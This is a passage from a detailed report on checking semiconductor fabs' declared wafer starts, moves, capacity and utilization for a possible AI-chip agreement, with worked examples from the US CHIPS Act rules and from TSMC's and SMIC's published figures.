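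Stöckermann and colleagues compare SMT2020, which has ten products, with data from a real fab that has a similar number of machines but more than ten times as many products. An inspector might need the lengths of more than 100 routes to predict the real fab's moves.

Fabs also run engineering lots for experiments, which adds moves. Hassoun and colleagues cite an estimate that these lots can make up as much as a third of the lots in progress, so a fab that counted only production moves could leave out much of its machines' work. *SMT2020*, by Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues, presents the finished testbed, which has four models, two of which include engineering lots.

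### Measuring by mask layer

Because chips vary widely in complexity, fabs often compare speed in days per mask layer, which is cycle time divided by the number of layers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, says that fabs take 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and that the best take 0.8. The article, published before 7nm chips were in production, gives 40 to 50 layers for a 28nm chip and a forecast of 80 to 85 for a 7nm chip.

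The measure makes different products easier to compare, but only roughly. In the simulated fab, the longer route has about 15% more steps per layer than the shorter one, and the layers of a newer process may be harder to make. FabTime also notes that fabs have to decide whether to count a reworked layer again.

An inspector can use days per layer to check declared starts. Suppose a fab has 100,000 wafers in progress, each with 80 layers, and declares 500 starts a day. Dividing WIP by starts gives a cycle time of 200 days, or 2.5 days per layer, which is very slow by Leachman's figures. The fab may be badly run or have many banked wafers, but it could also be starting 1,000 wafers a day, which would give a much more ordinary 1.25 days per layer.

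### Comparing moves with machine logs

Moves are easiest to check at a single type of machine. A camera pointed at a lithography machine can count wafer visits, which are also what wafer moves measure, so totals from the camera, the machine's log and the MES should be similar if they cover the same steps and types of wafer.

Suppose the fab with 1,000 starts a day makes chips with 80 mask layers, and each wafer visits a lithography machine once per layer. The machines should then handle 80,000 wafer visits a day. If their logs contain 84,000, the inspector has to account for the extra 4,000.

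Rework could account for some of the 4,000 unexplained visits a day. In Hassoun and colleagues' model, about a third of lithography steps allow rework, at rates of 0.5% to 2%, so the fab would repeat at most about 530 visits a day. Test wafers and engineering lots might explain the other 3,470 or so, and the fab should be able to show which wafers and lots they were. If it couldn't explain any of the 4,000, that would be enough visits to put 50 undeclared wafers a day through all 80 layers.

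The inspector needs the logs because a fab that hides wafers would presumably also leave their moves out of the MES. The move count in the MES would then match the number expected from the declared starts.

This check can miss small diversions. The 167 wafers that could carry 10,000 H100-size dies would make 133,600 moves on an 800-step route. That is less than 0.6% of the fab's 24 million moves in a month, so ordinary changes in rework or inspection could easily hide it.

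### Why moves don't give output

Comparing two fabs by their moves makes sense only if both define a move the same way and make similar products. One fab could report ten times as many moves as another because it logs steps instead of stages. FabTime also notes that a fab's moves fall when it cuts unnecessary steps, even if it finishes as many wafers as before.

Even within one fab, dividing moves per day by the number of steps gives the daily output only when production is steady. A new fab that began starting 1,000 wafers a day on the 100-day route 50 days ago has 50,000 wafers in progress and makes 400,000 moves a day. The division gives 500 outs a day, but the fab hasn't finished any wafers yet. A fab that started 1,000 wafers a day on the same route until 50 days ago also makes 400,000 moves a day, and it is still finishing 1,000 wafers a day.

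An inspector can tell these two fabs apart by asking for the number of moves in each part of the route. Many fabs should have these figures because managers use them to keep wafers flowing evenly. *Highly Accurate Management in Dynamically Changing Fab* (2009), for example, divides the process into segments and keeps turns uniform in each. If the 800-step route has ten segments of 80 steps, the new fab makes 80,000 moves a day in each of the first five segments and none in the last five. The fab that has stopped starting wafers makes none in the first five and 80,000 a day in each of the last five.

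The same figures could reveal wafers added partway through the process. If a steady fab added 50 undeclared wafers a day at the halfway point and logged their moves, the first five segments would still show 80,000 moves a day each, but the last five would show 84,000 each.

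## Converting wafer counts into capacity and 300mm equivalents

A fab's capacity, the number of wafers it could process in a month or a year, depends on how many steps its products need, as do its daily moves. Companies and trade groups usually give capacity as one number without saying which products they assumed. When they add up several fabs, they often also convert wafers of different sizes to a single size. Anyone comparing a declared wafer count with a published capacity needs to understand how capacity depends on the products and how wafer sizes are converted.

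### Converting by area

A wafer is a disc, so its area depends on the square of its diameter. A 300mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200mm wafer, and a 150mm wafer has a quarter of the area of a 300mm one:

(300/200)² = 2.25

(150/300)² = 0.25

In the other direction, a 200mm wafer counts as 1 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.444, of a 300mm wafer. A fab that starts 45,000 200mm wafers a month therefore starts 20,000 300mm equivalents. Some publications use 8-inch and 12-inch equivalents instead, after the everyday names for 200mm and 300mm wafers. The conversion is the same, because (12/8)² is also 2.25.

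The choice of unit can more than double a reported capacity figure. SEMI (2025) forecast that the world's 300mm capacity would grow by 7% a year from the end of 2024 and reach 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028. At that rate, capacity would pass 10 million wafers a month in 2027. An article could just as correctly report those 10 million wafers as 22.5 million 200mm equivalents.

Working back from the same forecast gives about 9.7 million 300mm wafers a month at the end of 2026. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) puts 200mm capacity at 7.9 million wafers a month in 2026. There are three ways to add the two:

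| Unit | 300mm fabs | 200mm fabs | Total | Share of 200mm fabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers of any size | 9.7 million | 7.9 million | 17.6 million | 45% |
| 300mm equivalents | 9.7 million | 3.5 million | 13.2 million | 27% |
| 200mm equivalents | 21.8 million | 7.9 million | 29.7 million | 27% |

The 300mm figure may be too low, because it comes from a 2025 forecast and chipmakers have bought a lot of equipment since then. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* (2026) forecasts that spending on equipment for 300mm fabs will rise 31% in 2026, to a record $149 billion.

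Old statistics are easy to misread for the same reason. The 2006 figure for worldwide wafer starts mentioned earlier was about 6.9 million a month in 200mm equivalents. Next to today's 13.2 million, it looks as if the industry has not quite doubled in 20 years. In 200mm equivalents today's figure is 29.7 million, more than four times as much. (This is still a rough comparison, since the old figure is for starts and the new one is for capacity.)

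### What equal area hides

Two fabs with the same capacity in 300mm equivalents have the same area of silicon and possibly nothing else in common.

They may not even make the same number of dies. Large dies waste a larger share of a small wafer, because a larger share of them would hang over the edge. By the approximation used earlier, about 60 reticle-size dies fit on a 300mm wafer but only about 21 fit on a 200mm wafer. That ratio is about 2.8, well above the area ratio of 2.25. For dies of 10mm² the ratio is 2.29, so the area conversion works much better for small chips.

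Machine time isn't proportional to wafer area either. An etching machine works on the whole surface at once, so it needs roughly as long for a 200mm wafer as for a 300mm one. A lithography machine exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time, so area matters more, but it also has to load and align each wafer whatever its size.

The number of mask layers makes a bigger difference. Suppose one fab starts 45,000 200mm wafers a month, with 20 layers each, and another starts 20,000 300mm wafers a month, with 80 layers each. In 300mm equivalents, both start 20,000 wafers a month. But the first fab's lithography machines handle 900,000 wafer visits a month, while the second fab's handle 1.6 million.

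A total in 300mm equivalents also combines chips with different uses, so the world total is a poor guide to how many AI processors could be made. EMSNow reports a SEMI projection that memory fabs will have capacity for 4.1 million 300mm wafers a month in 2026, more than 40% of the estimated world total of 9.7 million. Only some of that memory capacity makes HBM, and much of the non-memory capacity makes chips unrelated to AI.

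For an inspector, the most serious problem with 300mm equivalents is that different mixes of wafer sizes can give the same total. Suppose a company starts 30,000 300mm wafers and 45,000 200mm wafers a month, and declares 50,000 300mm equivalents. If it then starts 1,000 more of the large wafers and 2,250 fewer of the small ones, it can truthfully declare 50,000 again. An agreement should therefore require the actual number of wafers of each diameter, from which anyone can calculate equivalents.

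### Design capacity, installed capacity and starts

People use "capacity" for at least two different numbers, and sometimes confuse both with actual production:

- Design capacity is what the fab could process once the company has installed all the machines it planned for.
- Installed capacity is what it could process with the machines it has now.
- Actual starts are the wafers it put into production.

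A new fab might have a building designed for 40,000 wafers a month, enough machines for 30,000, and orders for only 24,000. The Semiconductor Industry Association told the US government that a plant's designed capacity and its output can differ significantly. It attributed the gap to market conditions, plants that are still increasing production, and machines that companies have ordered but not yet installed.

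Design capacity is the easiest of the three to find, because companies announce it when they plan a fab. It is also the least useful for checking a declaration, because the fab may take years to reach it or never reach it at all. Installed capacity is more useful, but it is a calculation that depends on assumptions about the machines and the products.

### How a fab loses a third of its capacity without losing a machine

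Take a fab with 20 lithography machines. Each processes 100 wafers an hour and is available for production for 600 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. The other 120 hours go to maintenance, breakdowns and test wafers. Together the machines can handle 1.2 million wafer visits a month:

20 × 100 × 600 = 1,200,000

If each wafer visits a lithography machine once per mask layer, the fab's capacity is that number divided by the number of layers. With 40-layer products:

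1,200,000 ÷ 40 = 30,000 wafers a month

The company then switches to products with 60 layers:

1,200,000 ÷ 60 = 20,000 wafers a month

The fab's capacity has fallen by a third, from 30,000 wafer starts to 20,000, even though it still has all its machines. If it made only 80-layer chips, it could process 15,000 wafers. An inspector who saw the drop in starts might suspect that the fab was hiding wafers, even though the machines were as busy as before.

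A fab could also use a change like this to hide wafers. Suppose it declares 20,000 starts a month of a 60-layer product that really has 55 layers. The declaration implies 1.2 million lithography visits a month, but the declared wafers need only 1.1 million. The other 100,000 visits are enough to put about 1,800 undeclared wafers a month through all 55 layers. The inspector therefore needs to check the number of layers as well as the number of wafers, for example by comparing the declared route with the masks that the lithography machines used.

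With mixed production, capacity depends on the average number of visits per wafer. If half the wafers have 40 layers and half have 60, the average wafer needs 50 visits, so capacity is 1,200,000 ÷ 50 = 24,000 wafers. Averaging the two capacities instead gives 25,000, which is too high.

This assumes that any lithography machine can do any layer, which is not true of an advanced fab. Suppose only four of the 20 machines use EUV light, and 20 of the product's 60 layers need it. Those four machines can handle 240,000 visits a month, enough for 12,000 wafers. The fab can't reach 20,000 wafers a month, even if its other 16 machines have time to spare.

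The four EUV machines are then the bottleneck, the group of machines that limits the whole fab. In other fabs, the bottleneck may not be lithography. Suppose the etching machines in the original 40-layer fab could process 33,000 wafers a month. Lithography would still limit the fab to 30,000. Buying four more lithography machines would raise the lithography limit to 36,000, but etching would become the bottleneck and hold the fab to 33,000. An inspector who counted only lithography machines would overestimate the gain.

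Capacity also changes with maintenance and upgrades. If each of the 20 machines loses another 30 hours a month to repairs, the fab's capacity with 40-layer products drops from 30,000 to 28,500. If new software instead lets them process 110 wafers an hour, capacity rises to 33,000.

This affects the proposal, described earlier, to estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. The estimate depends on the inspector's assumptions about the number of layers, machine speed and working hours. For a safe upper limit, the inspector should assume that the fab makes the product with the fewest layers among those that would break the agreement, runs its machines at top speed, and has very little downtime. The result will probably be far above the fab's normal output.

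### Utilization above 100%

Utilization is actual production divided by capacity. Since capacity depends on assumptions, so does utilization. Suppose the fab in the example was designed for 40,000 wafers a month and starts 24,000, half with 40 layers and half with 60:

| Capacity used for the calculation | Wafers a month | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Design capacity | 40,000 | 60% |
| Installed capacity for 40-layer products | 30,000 | 80% |
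| Installed capacity for this mix | 24,000 | 100% |
| Installed capacity for 60-layer products | 20,000 | 120% |

The last row shows the simplest way for a fab to exceed 100%. The company calculated its capacity for complex products and then received more orders for simple ones, so a figure above 100% can be accurate.

A figure above 100% has several other ordinary explanations. The fab may have postponed maintenance to finish an urgent order, or its machines may have broken down less than planned. It may have added machines partway through the quarter but calculated the figure using its capacity at the start. Engineers may have given up machine time they had reserved for experiments. If the company divides shipments by capacity, as in the earlier example from TSMC and UMC, shipping wafers from stock can also raise the figure above 100%.

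Utilization well below 100% isn't suspicious in itself, because wafers arrive at machines irregularly and queues grow very quickly when the machines have little spare time. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one machine and random arrivals, the average time a wafer spends waiting and being processed is the processing time divided by (1 − utilization). That is five times the processing time at 80% utilization, ten times at 90%, and twenty times at 95%. Real fabs do better than this because they schedule their wafers, but they still have good reason to leave some capacity unused.

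To check a declaration against a fab's utilization percentage, an inspector needs the number of wafer starts, the capacity, the date of the capacity figure, and the layers and working hours used to calculate it. A report of 85% utilization with none of these is close to useless for this purpose.

### The US government chooses a unit

The United States has had to define fab capacity in law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered companies money to build chip plants in the country. To avoid subsidizing their expansion in China, Congress attached conditions that officials call guardrails.

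*Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*, in Part 231 of Title 15 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, bars an award recipient and other companies in its group, for ten years after the award, from any "significant transaction" involving a "material expansion" of chip manufacturing capacity in a foreign country of concern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists these countries as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. A company that breaks the ban can lose its whole award.

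There are two exceptions, both for older "legacy" chips. One covers plants that already make them. The other covers expansions that mainly serve the local market, meaning at least 85% of the output by value must end up in final products used there. Logic chips count as legacy if they are from the 28-nanometer generation or older. Chips with the newer three-dimensional transistors don't qualify, which rules out today's large AI processors.

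NIST published a proposed rule in March 2023 and received 27 sets of comments. The final version, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), came out that September and explains why NIST accepted or rejected the main suggestions. This makes it an unusually good record of the debate between government and industry over how to measure a fab.

### Starts per year and stacked wafers

The proposed rule measured a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. Several commenters, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wanted a yearly measure, and NIST agreed. Under a monthly measure, a fab that averaged 30,000 starts but reached 33,000 in one busy month could have appeared to expand by 10%.

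For fabs that bond wafers together, NIST also agreed to commenters' request to measure capacity in stacked wafers per year. The final rule also uses wafers per year for plants that make blank wafers and packages per year for plants that package chips.

Counting stacks matches what the fab produces, but it can hide growth in the number of wafers processed. A fab with a capacity of 120,000 two-wafer stacks a year processes 240,000 wafers. If it moved to three-wafer stacks and still made 120,000 a year, it would process 360,000 wafers. The rule also doesn't cover how to add stacked and ordinary wafers in a fab that makes both.

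The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations omit several details an inspector would want. They don't specify which event counts as a wafer start. The definition of a fab's capacity also doesn't mention wafer diameter or mask layers, so one start of a 200mm wafer with 20 layers counts the same as one start of a 300mm wafer with 80.

These gaps matter less here than they would in a treaty that added up wafers from many companies. The rule compares each fab only with its own recorded capacity, so a fab can use almost any definition of a wafer start as long as it keeps the same one for ten years. The comparison is no longer valid if the fab changes its wafer size or products.

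### Why the limit depends on floor space

The proposed rule defined a material expansion as any addition of space or equipment that increased a plant's capacity by more than 5%. Companies objected that they would break the limit just by keeping their plants up to date. The Semiconductor Industry Association explained that new machines usually process more wafers than the ones they replace, and that the older models may no longer be on sale. Software and engineering improvements also raise capacity. The association suggested counting only new space or production lines, arguing that physical expansions are easier to identify than changes in output and depend less on the company and its technology.

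NIST largely agreed, reasoning that the size of a fab's cleanroom, the dust-free hall that holds the machines, indicates how much the fab can produce. Unlike wafer starts, cleanroom space doesn't normally fluctuate or change with routine upgrades. NIST also called it "substantially easier to monitor".

The final rule still measures the 5% in wafer starts, but only counts increases that come from a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space. Suppose a company's agreement with the government records a capacity of 360,000 starts a year, which limits the increase to 18,000. If the company builds a cleanroom that adds 10,000 starts and later another that adds 9,000, it exceeds the limit because the combined increase is 19,000. If it instead gains 36,000 starts by replacing old machines with faster ones in the same rooms, it has not made a material expansion.

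NIST's own explanations are a little less precise than the rule. Its guide says existing plants may expand capacity by 5% over ten years, which sounds like a limit on all growth. But the rule counts only growth from added space or lines, and the guide says the rule prevails where the two conflict.

Floor space shows how many machines a fab could hold, and an inspector could spot a new building in satellite images. But some cleanrooms are half empty, so a fab could add machines without any construction. If the fab with 20 lithography machines has room for 27, filling the space could raise its lithography limit from 30,000 to 40,500 wafers a month. NIST might treat the extra machines as a new production line, but the rule doesn't define that term.

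The layer problem remains as well. Suppose the same fab does build a new cleanroom, adds ten lithography machines and moves from 40-layer to 60-layer products:

30 × 100 × 600 ÷ 60 = 30,000 wafers a month

The fab now has 50% more lithography machines and can do 50% more lithography, but its capacity in wafer starts hasn't changed, so on a simple reading of the rule it hasn't expanded. NIST did intend to let companies upgrade the technology in existing plants, provided they obeyed export controls and didn't increase overall production capacity. The same rule would leave a serious gap in an agreement on AI chips, because such an agreement would be meant to detect moves to more complex chips.

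A second limit applies to plants that make legacy chips. They can lose their exemption as existing facilities if they add cleanroom space, lines or other physical space that raises capacity by 10% or more, under the Code of Federal Regulations' definition of *Significant renovations*. Such a plant could still expand under the other exception if it mainly served the local market. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked NIST to raise the first limit from 5% to 10% and the second from 10% to 15%, but NIST refused both changes.

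NIST did drop a smaller proposed threshold, which would have counted a series of transactions as significant once they totaled $100,000. The association had objected that replacing a single piece of equipment was nearly certain to cost more than that. NIST instead left the definition of a significant transaction to each company's agreement.

### Designed or actual capacity

A 5% limit also depends on the starting capacity, which the proposed rule defined in two ways. It described an existing facility as one operating at the capacity "for which it was designed", but also defined existing facilities by their capacity when the company signed its agreement. The commenters pointed out that the two could differ greatly. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted NIST to use designed capacity, including any part not yet in production, and suggested that companies could prove it with construction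 plans.

The choice of baseline matters more than the percentage. Suppose a fab was designed for 40,000 wafers a month but has machines for 24,000. A 5% allowance lets it expand to 25,200 wafers a month if the baseline is actual capacity, or to 42,000 if the baseline is designed capacity. The larger figure is 75% above the fab's actual capacity.

NIST solved this by writing a baseline for each plant into the company's agreement. For a working plant, the Secretary of Commerce bases the figure on past measurements of its capacity. For a plant that the company is still equipping, expanding or modernizing, the Secretary may use the planned capacity or any appropriate lower figure. This is sensible for a government dealing with a few companies, and NIST estimated that the rule might affect fewer than ten. But in an international agreement, each country would have a strong incentive to argue for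 the highest baseline it could get.

A baseline set by capacity also allows actual production to rise. A fab that could process 30,000 wafers a month but starts only 18,000 can increase its starts by two-thirds without expanding. That was acceptable to Congress, which wanted to limit investment in new plants. A treaty that limited the number of AI chips would have to count wafer starts or outs as well.

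### The missing new fabs

The September rule defined a material expansion as an increase in the capacity of "an existing facility". Read literally, this restricted a company from enlarging an existing fab by 6% but not from building a new one next door.

In December 2023, NIST published a correction under the same title. NIST said that the wording had caused confusion, that it had always meant to cover new plants, and that the commenters had understood this. The definition now covers both capacity growth of more than 5% from added space or lines at an existing plant and any construction of a new plant. A new plant gets no 5% allowance because it has no earlier capacity to measure growth against, but the exception for legacy chips that serve the local market can still apply.

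The drafters of a treaty on AI chips could easily make a similar mistake. If the treaty limited each declared fab to a percentage above its baseline, it would need a separate rule for fabs that didn't exist when the parties signed.

### Changes since 2023

The definitions appear to have stayed the same since that correction. The Code of Federal Regulations used the same capacity units in February 2026, and the ban and the 10% limit were in force in June 2026.

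The conditions around them have changed more. In August 2025 the US government took a stake in Intel, one of the companies with a CHIPS award. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, reports that the Department of Commerce removed the project milestones, the requirement to share some of the projects' cash flow, and most of the other restrictions. The limits on expanding capacity in certain foreign countries still apply, and Intel may have to repay some or all of the money if it breaks them.

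## Comparing the figures that chipmakers publish

Publicly traded chipmakers report wafer figures to investors, so an inspector can learn something about a company before visiting its fabs. Because these figures are meant to show how the business is doing, they are often hard to use as a count of wafers.

TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in mainland China are useful to compare because they are the two largest pure-play foundries, companies that only make chips to other firms' designs. Both publish their capacity and shipments, but in different units and over different periods. The table uses 2025 figures from TSMC's quarterly management report, TSMC's annual report and SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026). SMIC has since published its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026), but a full year is easier to compare with TSMC's figures. The formula for SMIC's utilization is from a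 footnote in its *Hong Kong Stock Announcement* (2024).

| | TSMC | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 12-inch equivalents | "Standard logic" 8-inch equivalents |
| Wafer starts | Not in its quarterly report | Not in its quarterly results |
| Wafers produced | Not in its quarterly report | 10,126,337 |
| Wafers shipped | 15,022,000 | 9,696,824 |
| Wafers in stock at the end of the year | Only the value of all inventories | 1,596,016 |
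| Capacity | More than 17 million a year | 1,022,750 a month at the end of September |
| Products assumed for that capacity | Not given with the figure | Not given with the figure, unless "standard logic" describes them |
| Utilization | Only whether it rose or fell | 93.5% |
| Utilization formula | Not in its quarterly report | Total wafer output divided by estimated quarterly capacity |

Other large chipmakers, such as UMC, GlobalFoundries, Samsung, SK hynix and Intel, may define these terms in still other ways, so an inspector would have to read each company's footnotes.

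The easiest mistake is to overlook the difference in units. TSMC reports its 15.0 million wafers in 12-inch equivalents, while SMIC's 9.7 million counts each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 wafers. Dividing SMIC's figure by 2.25 gives about 4.31 million 12-inch equivalents, so TSMC shipped about three and a half times as many. Without the conversion, the ratio would appear to be only about one and a half.

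Chipmakers' revenue per wafer can differ greatly, even when they count wafers in the same unit. In 2025, TSMC's revenue was $122.4 billion, or about $8,100 per 12-inch equivalent wafer, while SMIC's was $9.3 billion, or about $2,200 per wafer. Some of the revenue came from other services, but TSMC's far more advanced chips probably explain most of the difference.

### Why 15 million out of 17 million is not TSMC's utilization

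Dividing TSMC's shipments by its capacity gives 15.022 ÷ 17, or about 88%. There are several problems with treating this ratio as TSMC's utilization.

The 17 million is a lower limit, because TSMC reports that its capacity "exceeded" that number. If the actual figure was 17.9 million, the result would be 84%. The annual report's summary also doesn't explain how TSMC counts capacity added during the year. A production line that opened in October could count for three months of capacity or for twelve.

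Shipments also come months after most of the work. TSMC shipped 16% more wafers in 2025 than in 2024. If its starts grew steadily at that rate and each wafer took three months from start to shipment, TSMC started about 15.6 million wafers in 2025. That is 92% of 17 million, compared with 88% based on shipments.

Test wafers, scrap and many engineering wafers use machine time but never ship. The figure of 17 million must also rest on some assumption about the mix of products, because TSMC made 12,682 different products in 2025, using 305 technologies.

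The quarterly report contains good evidence that TSMC doesn't calculate utilization from shipments. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, its shipments fell by 3%, from 4.085 million wafers to 3.961 million. Yet TSMC attributes its better profit margin over the same period partly to higher utilization. If utilization were shipments divided by capacity, it could have risen only if capacity had fallen by more than 3%. That is very unlikely for a company that spent $40.9 billion on buildings and equipment that year.

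The report doesn't explain why TSMC's utilization rose as its shipments fell. A shift to more complex chips seems more likely than a buildup of finished wafers, because the value of TSMC's inventories hardly changed. The share of wafer revenue from its 3nm process, the most advanced on the list, also rose from 23% to 28% between the two quarters. More complex chips need more layers per wafer, which would raise utilization.

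The quarterly report doesn't define a shipped wafer, so a reader can't tell whether its shipment figure counts a stacked wafer as one or two, or whether it includes interposer wafers. The report also gives the figure to the nearest thousand, so rounding alone could put it off by up to 500 wafers, about three times the 167 that could carry 10,000 H100-size dies.

### Four large fabs or six

TSMC's annual report lists four "GIGAFAB" plants in Taiwan, the company's name for its largest 12-inch fabs. On its website, TSMC lists six. Both give the same total capacity of more than 17 million wafers in 2025, and the rest of the list is identical:

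- four 8-inch fabs and one 6-inch fab in Taiwan
- 12-inch fabs in Nanjing, Arizona and Japan
- two 8-inch fabs, one in the US state of Washington and one in China.

The most likely explanation is that the website includes two newer plants. In the manufacturing chapter of its annual report, TSMC lists the four as Fabs 12, 14, 15 and 18 and says their most advanced process is 3nm. TSMC mentions its 2nm production bases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung separately. Adding these would give six, though neither page confirms this.

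An inspector would need to know whether the total of "more than 17 million" includes the two extra plants. TSMC may have counted their capacity all along and left them off one list, or it may have updated the list on its website without updating the total. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reports that TSMC started 50,000 to 60,000 2nm wafers a month in the first half of 2026. That is 600,000 to 720,000 a year, or about 4% of 17 million, so "more than 17 million" could be true with or without those wafers. Yet they could carry at least 36 million large dies a year before yield loss.

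The number of fabs is also a poor guide to the number of buildings. The four plants have a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers a year, an average of about 270,000 a month each. That is nearly three times the 100,000 a month that the leading-edge fab in SEMI's example starts. A single numbered fab may therefore be a whole campus, so an agreement that lists fabs by name should also list their buildings.

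### Revenue by process, but not wafers

For an agreement on AI chips, the total number of wafers matters less than the number made on each advanced process. TSMC publishes a breakdown by process, but of revenue, not wafers. In 2025, 3nm accounted for 24% of its wafer revenue, 5nm for 36% and 7nm for 14%.

These percentages can't be applied directly to wafer counts. Taking 36% of 15.022 million gives 5.4 million 5nm wafers, but that is an upper limit at best. The real number was probably much lower, because a 5nm wafer presumably sells for more than the average wafer. The draft treaty described earlier relies on most AI chips coming from versions of TSMC's 5nm process, but the 5nm wafers also include phone chips and other products.

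A process can account for a much larger share of a chipmaker's revenue than of its wafers. TrendForce reports that TSMC started nearly 150,000 3nm wafers a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would start nearly 1.8 million a year, equal to 12% of all the wafers TSMC shipped in 2025. 3nm earned twice that share of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025. The wafer starts are from 2026 and TSMC was increasing its 3nm production, so 3nm's share of wafers in 2025 was probably below 12%.

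Such estimates are useful but weak evidence. TrendForce takes its numbers from a newspaper, the *Economic Daily News*, which attributes them to unnamed sources. The article also doesn't specify whether its forecast of 180,000 3nm "wafers per month" by early in the fourth quarter refers to capacity, starts or finished wafers. It forecasts more than 80,000 starts at 2nm and more than 260,000 "wafer starts" for 3nm and 2nm together, so the 180,000 must also be starts for the sum to work.

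TSMC also leaves some names out of its annual report, listing its suppliers of blank wafers as companies A to E and its largest customer, with 19% of revenue, as Customer A. An inspector comparing blanks delivered with wafers started would have to get the suppliers' names and delivery records from TSMC.

### What is a "standard logic" wafer?

SMIC's annual report gives all quantities in "standard logic 8-inch equivalent wafers" unless otherwise specified. To convert standard logic 12-inch wafers to this unit, SMIC multiplies their number by 2.25. SMIC's definition of the unit does not explain what makes a wafer "standard logic".

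The phrase could mean an ordinary wafer, counted by area. It could also mean the product that SMIC assumes when it calculates capacity. Or SMIC could be adjusting for complexity, so that a wafer needing 50% more work than a standard one counts as 1.5 wafers.

One set of figures supports a plain conversion by area, at least for capacity. In the third quarter of 2024, SMIC reported adding capacity for 21,000 12-inch wafers a month. Its total capacity rose from 837,000 to 884,250 8-inch equivalents, an increase of 47,250:

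21,000 × 2.25 = 47,250

The match is exact, but it doesn't rule out an adjustment for complexity. SMIC could have calculated the 21,000 figure by assuming that the new machines would make a standard logic product.

SMIC's figure of 9,696,824 is not the number of discs that left its fabs, even though the annual report gives the unit as "piece". If SMIC doesn't adjust for complexity, the figure could represent anything from about 4.3 million wafers, if all were 12-inch, to 9.7 million, if all were 8-inch.

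SMIC splits the two sizes only by revenue, with 77.1% from 12-inch wafers and 22.9% from 8-inch wafers. If both sizes earned the same per unit of area, SMIC shipped about 3.3 million 12-inch wafers and 2.2 million 8-inch wafers, or 5.5 million physical wafers in total. The 12-inch wafers probably earned more per unit of area, because companies tend to make their newer chips on them. In that case, SMIC shipped fewer 12-inch wafers than this estimate, but more wafers in total.

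### The gap between SMIC's capacity and its shipments

SMIC publishes a utilization rate and TSMC doesn't, so it should be possible to estimate how many wafers SMIC made and compare the result with its shipments. For the third quarter of 2025, SMIC reported a monthly capacity of 1,022,750 wafers and utilization of 95.8%. Three months at that rate would give:

3 × 1,022,750 × 0.958 ≈ 2,939,000

SMIC shipped 2,499,465 8-inch-equivalent wafers, about 440,000 (15%) fewer. The gap is about 195,000 wafers in 12-inch equivalents, which could hold nearly 12 million reticle-size dies before yield loss.

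This gap doesn't show that SMIC hid any wafers, because the calculation combines three published numbers that may not be comparable, and much of SMIC's production is older kinds of chip. But an inspector would have to explain a gap this large before using the same numbers to look for a few hundred missing wafers.

The same calculation for three earlier quarters gives very different gaps:

| Quarter | Monthly capacity | Utilization | Implied output | Shipments | Gap |
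|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 837,000 | 85.2% | 2,139,000 | 2,112,000 | 1% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 884,250 | 90.4% | 2,398,000 | 2,122,000 | 12% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 991,250 | 92.5% | 2,751,000 | 2,390,000 | 13% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,022,750 | 95.8% | 2,939,000 | 2,499,000 | 15% |

A constant share of wafers going unsold every quarter could not explain this on its own. For example, if 10% of SMIC's output were always engineering wafers that it never sold, the gap in the second quarter of 2024 should have been about 10%, unless SMIC also sold many wafers from stock.

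News reports don't help much with the definitions. *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits* rounds the figures for the third quarter of 2025 and describes utilization only as a measure of "production intensity". SMIC's footnotes are more useful for testing the possible explanations.

### Does capacity at the end of the quarter explain it?

According to a footnote in SMIC's quarterly results, the monthly capacity figure is for the end of the quarter. Multiplying it by three therefore overstates the quarter's total capacity if SMIC installed new machines during the quarter.

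Growth in capacity during the quarter explains only a small part of the 15% gap. SMIC's capacity was 991,250 at the end of June 2025 and 1,022,750 at the end of September. If it rose steadily, the average was 1,007,000 and the gap falls to about 14%. If all the new capacity was added on the last day of September, SMIC had only 991,250 for the whole quarter, and the gap is still 12%.

The utilization formula could explain more of the gap. It divides output by an estimated quarterly capacity, which may not be three times the published monthly figure. For instance, SMIC might leave out new machines until engineers have approved them for production. But to explain the whole gap, the estimate would have to be equivalent to about 870,000 wafers a month. That is less than SMIC's published capacity a year earlier, so the delay in counting new machines would have to be more than a year.

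There is also some evidence against a long delay. SMIC (2022) reported that utilization fell five percentage points in the third quarter of that year, to 92.1%. Management attributed the drop to weaker demand, annual maintenance at one fab and an increase of 32,000 wafers in monthly capacity. New capacity could lower utilization only if SMIC had already included it in the formula.

The same statement makes maintenance an unlikely cause of the gap. If SMIC subtracted maintenance time when it estimated capacity, planned maintenance would not lower utilization. Maintenance did lower it, so the published rate probably already reflects the lost time. Maintenance would then lower both the implied output and the shipments, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

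### How much went into stock

SMIC could also have finished wafers and kept them in stock. The table of production, sales and stock in its annual report shows that in 2025 as a whole, SMIC produced 10,126,337 wafers and sold 9,696,824, so it made 429,513 more than it sold.

SMIC's stock at the end of the year was 1,596,016 wafers, 36.8% more than a year earlier. The earlier stock was therefore about 1,166,700 wafers, and the increase was about 429,300. The two results agree to within a few hundred wafers, a difference that rounding in the percentage can account for. SMIC attributes the increase to building up stock in advance.

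The check shows that the table is consistent, but it could not detect wafers that SMIC had left out of all three columns. It could also miss a few hundred wafers left out of only one column, because the percentage is rounded.

To see how much of the gap the stock explains, the implied output has to cover the same year. SMIC's monthly capacity was 884,250 in September 2024, 991,250 in June 2025 and 1,022,750 in September 2025. If it rose steadily between those dates and stayed level for the last three months of the year, the average for 2025 was about 985,000. Utilization for the year was 93.5%:

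12 × 985,000 × 0.935 ≈ 11,050,000

| | 8-inch equivalents |
|---|---|
| Output implied by capacity and utilization | 11.05 million |
| Production that SMIC reported | 10.13 million |
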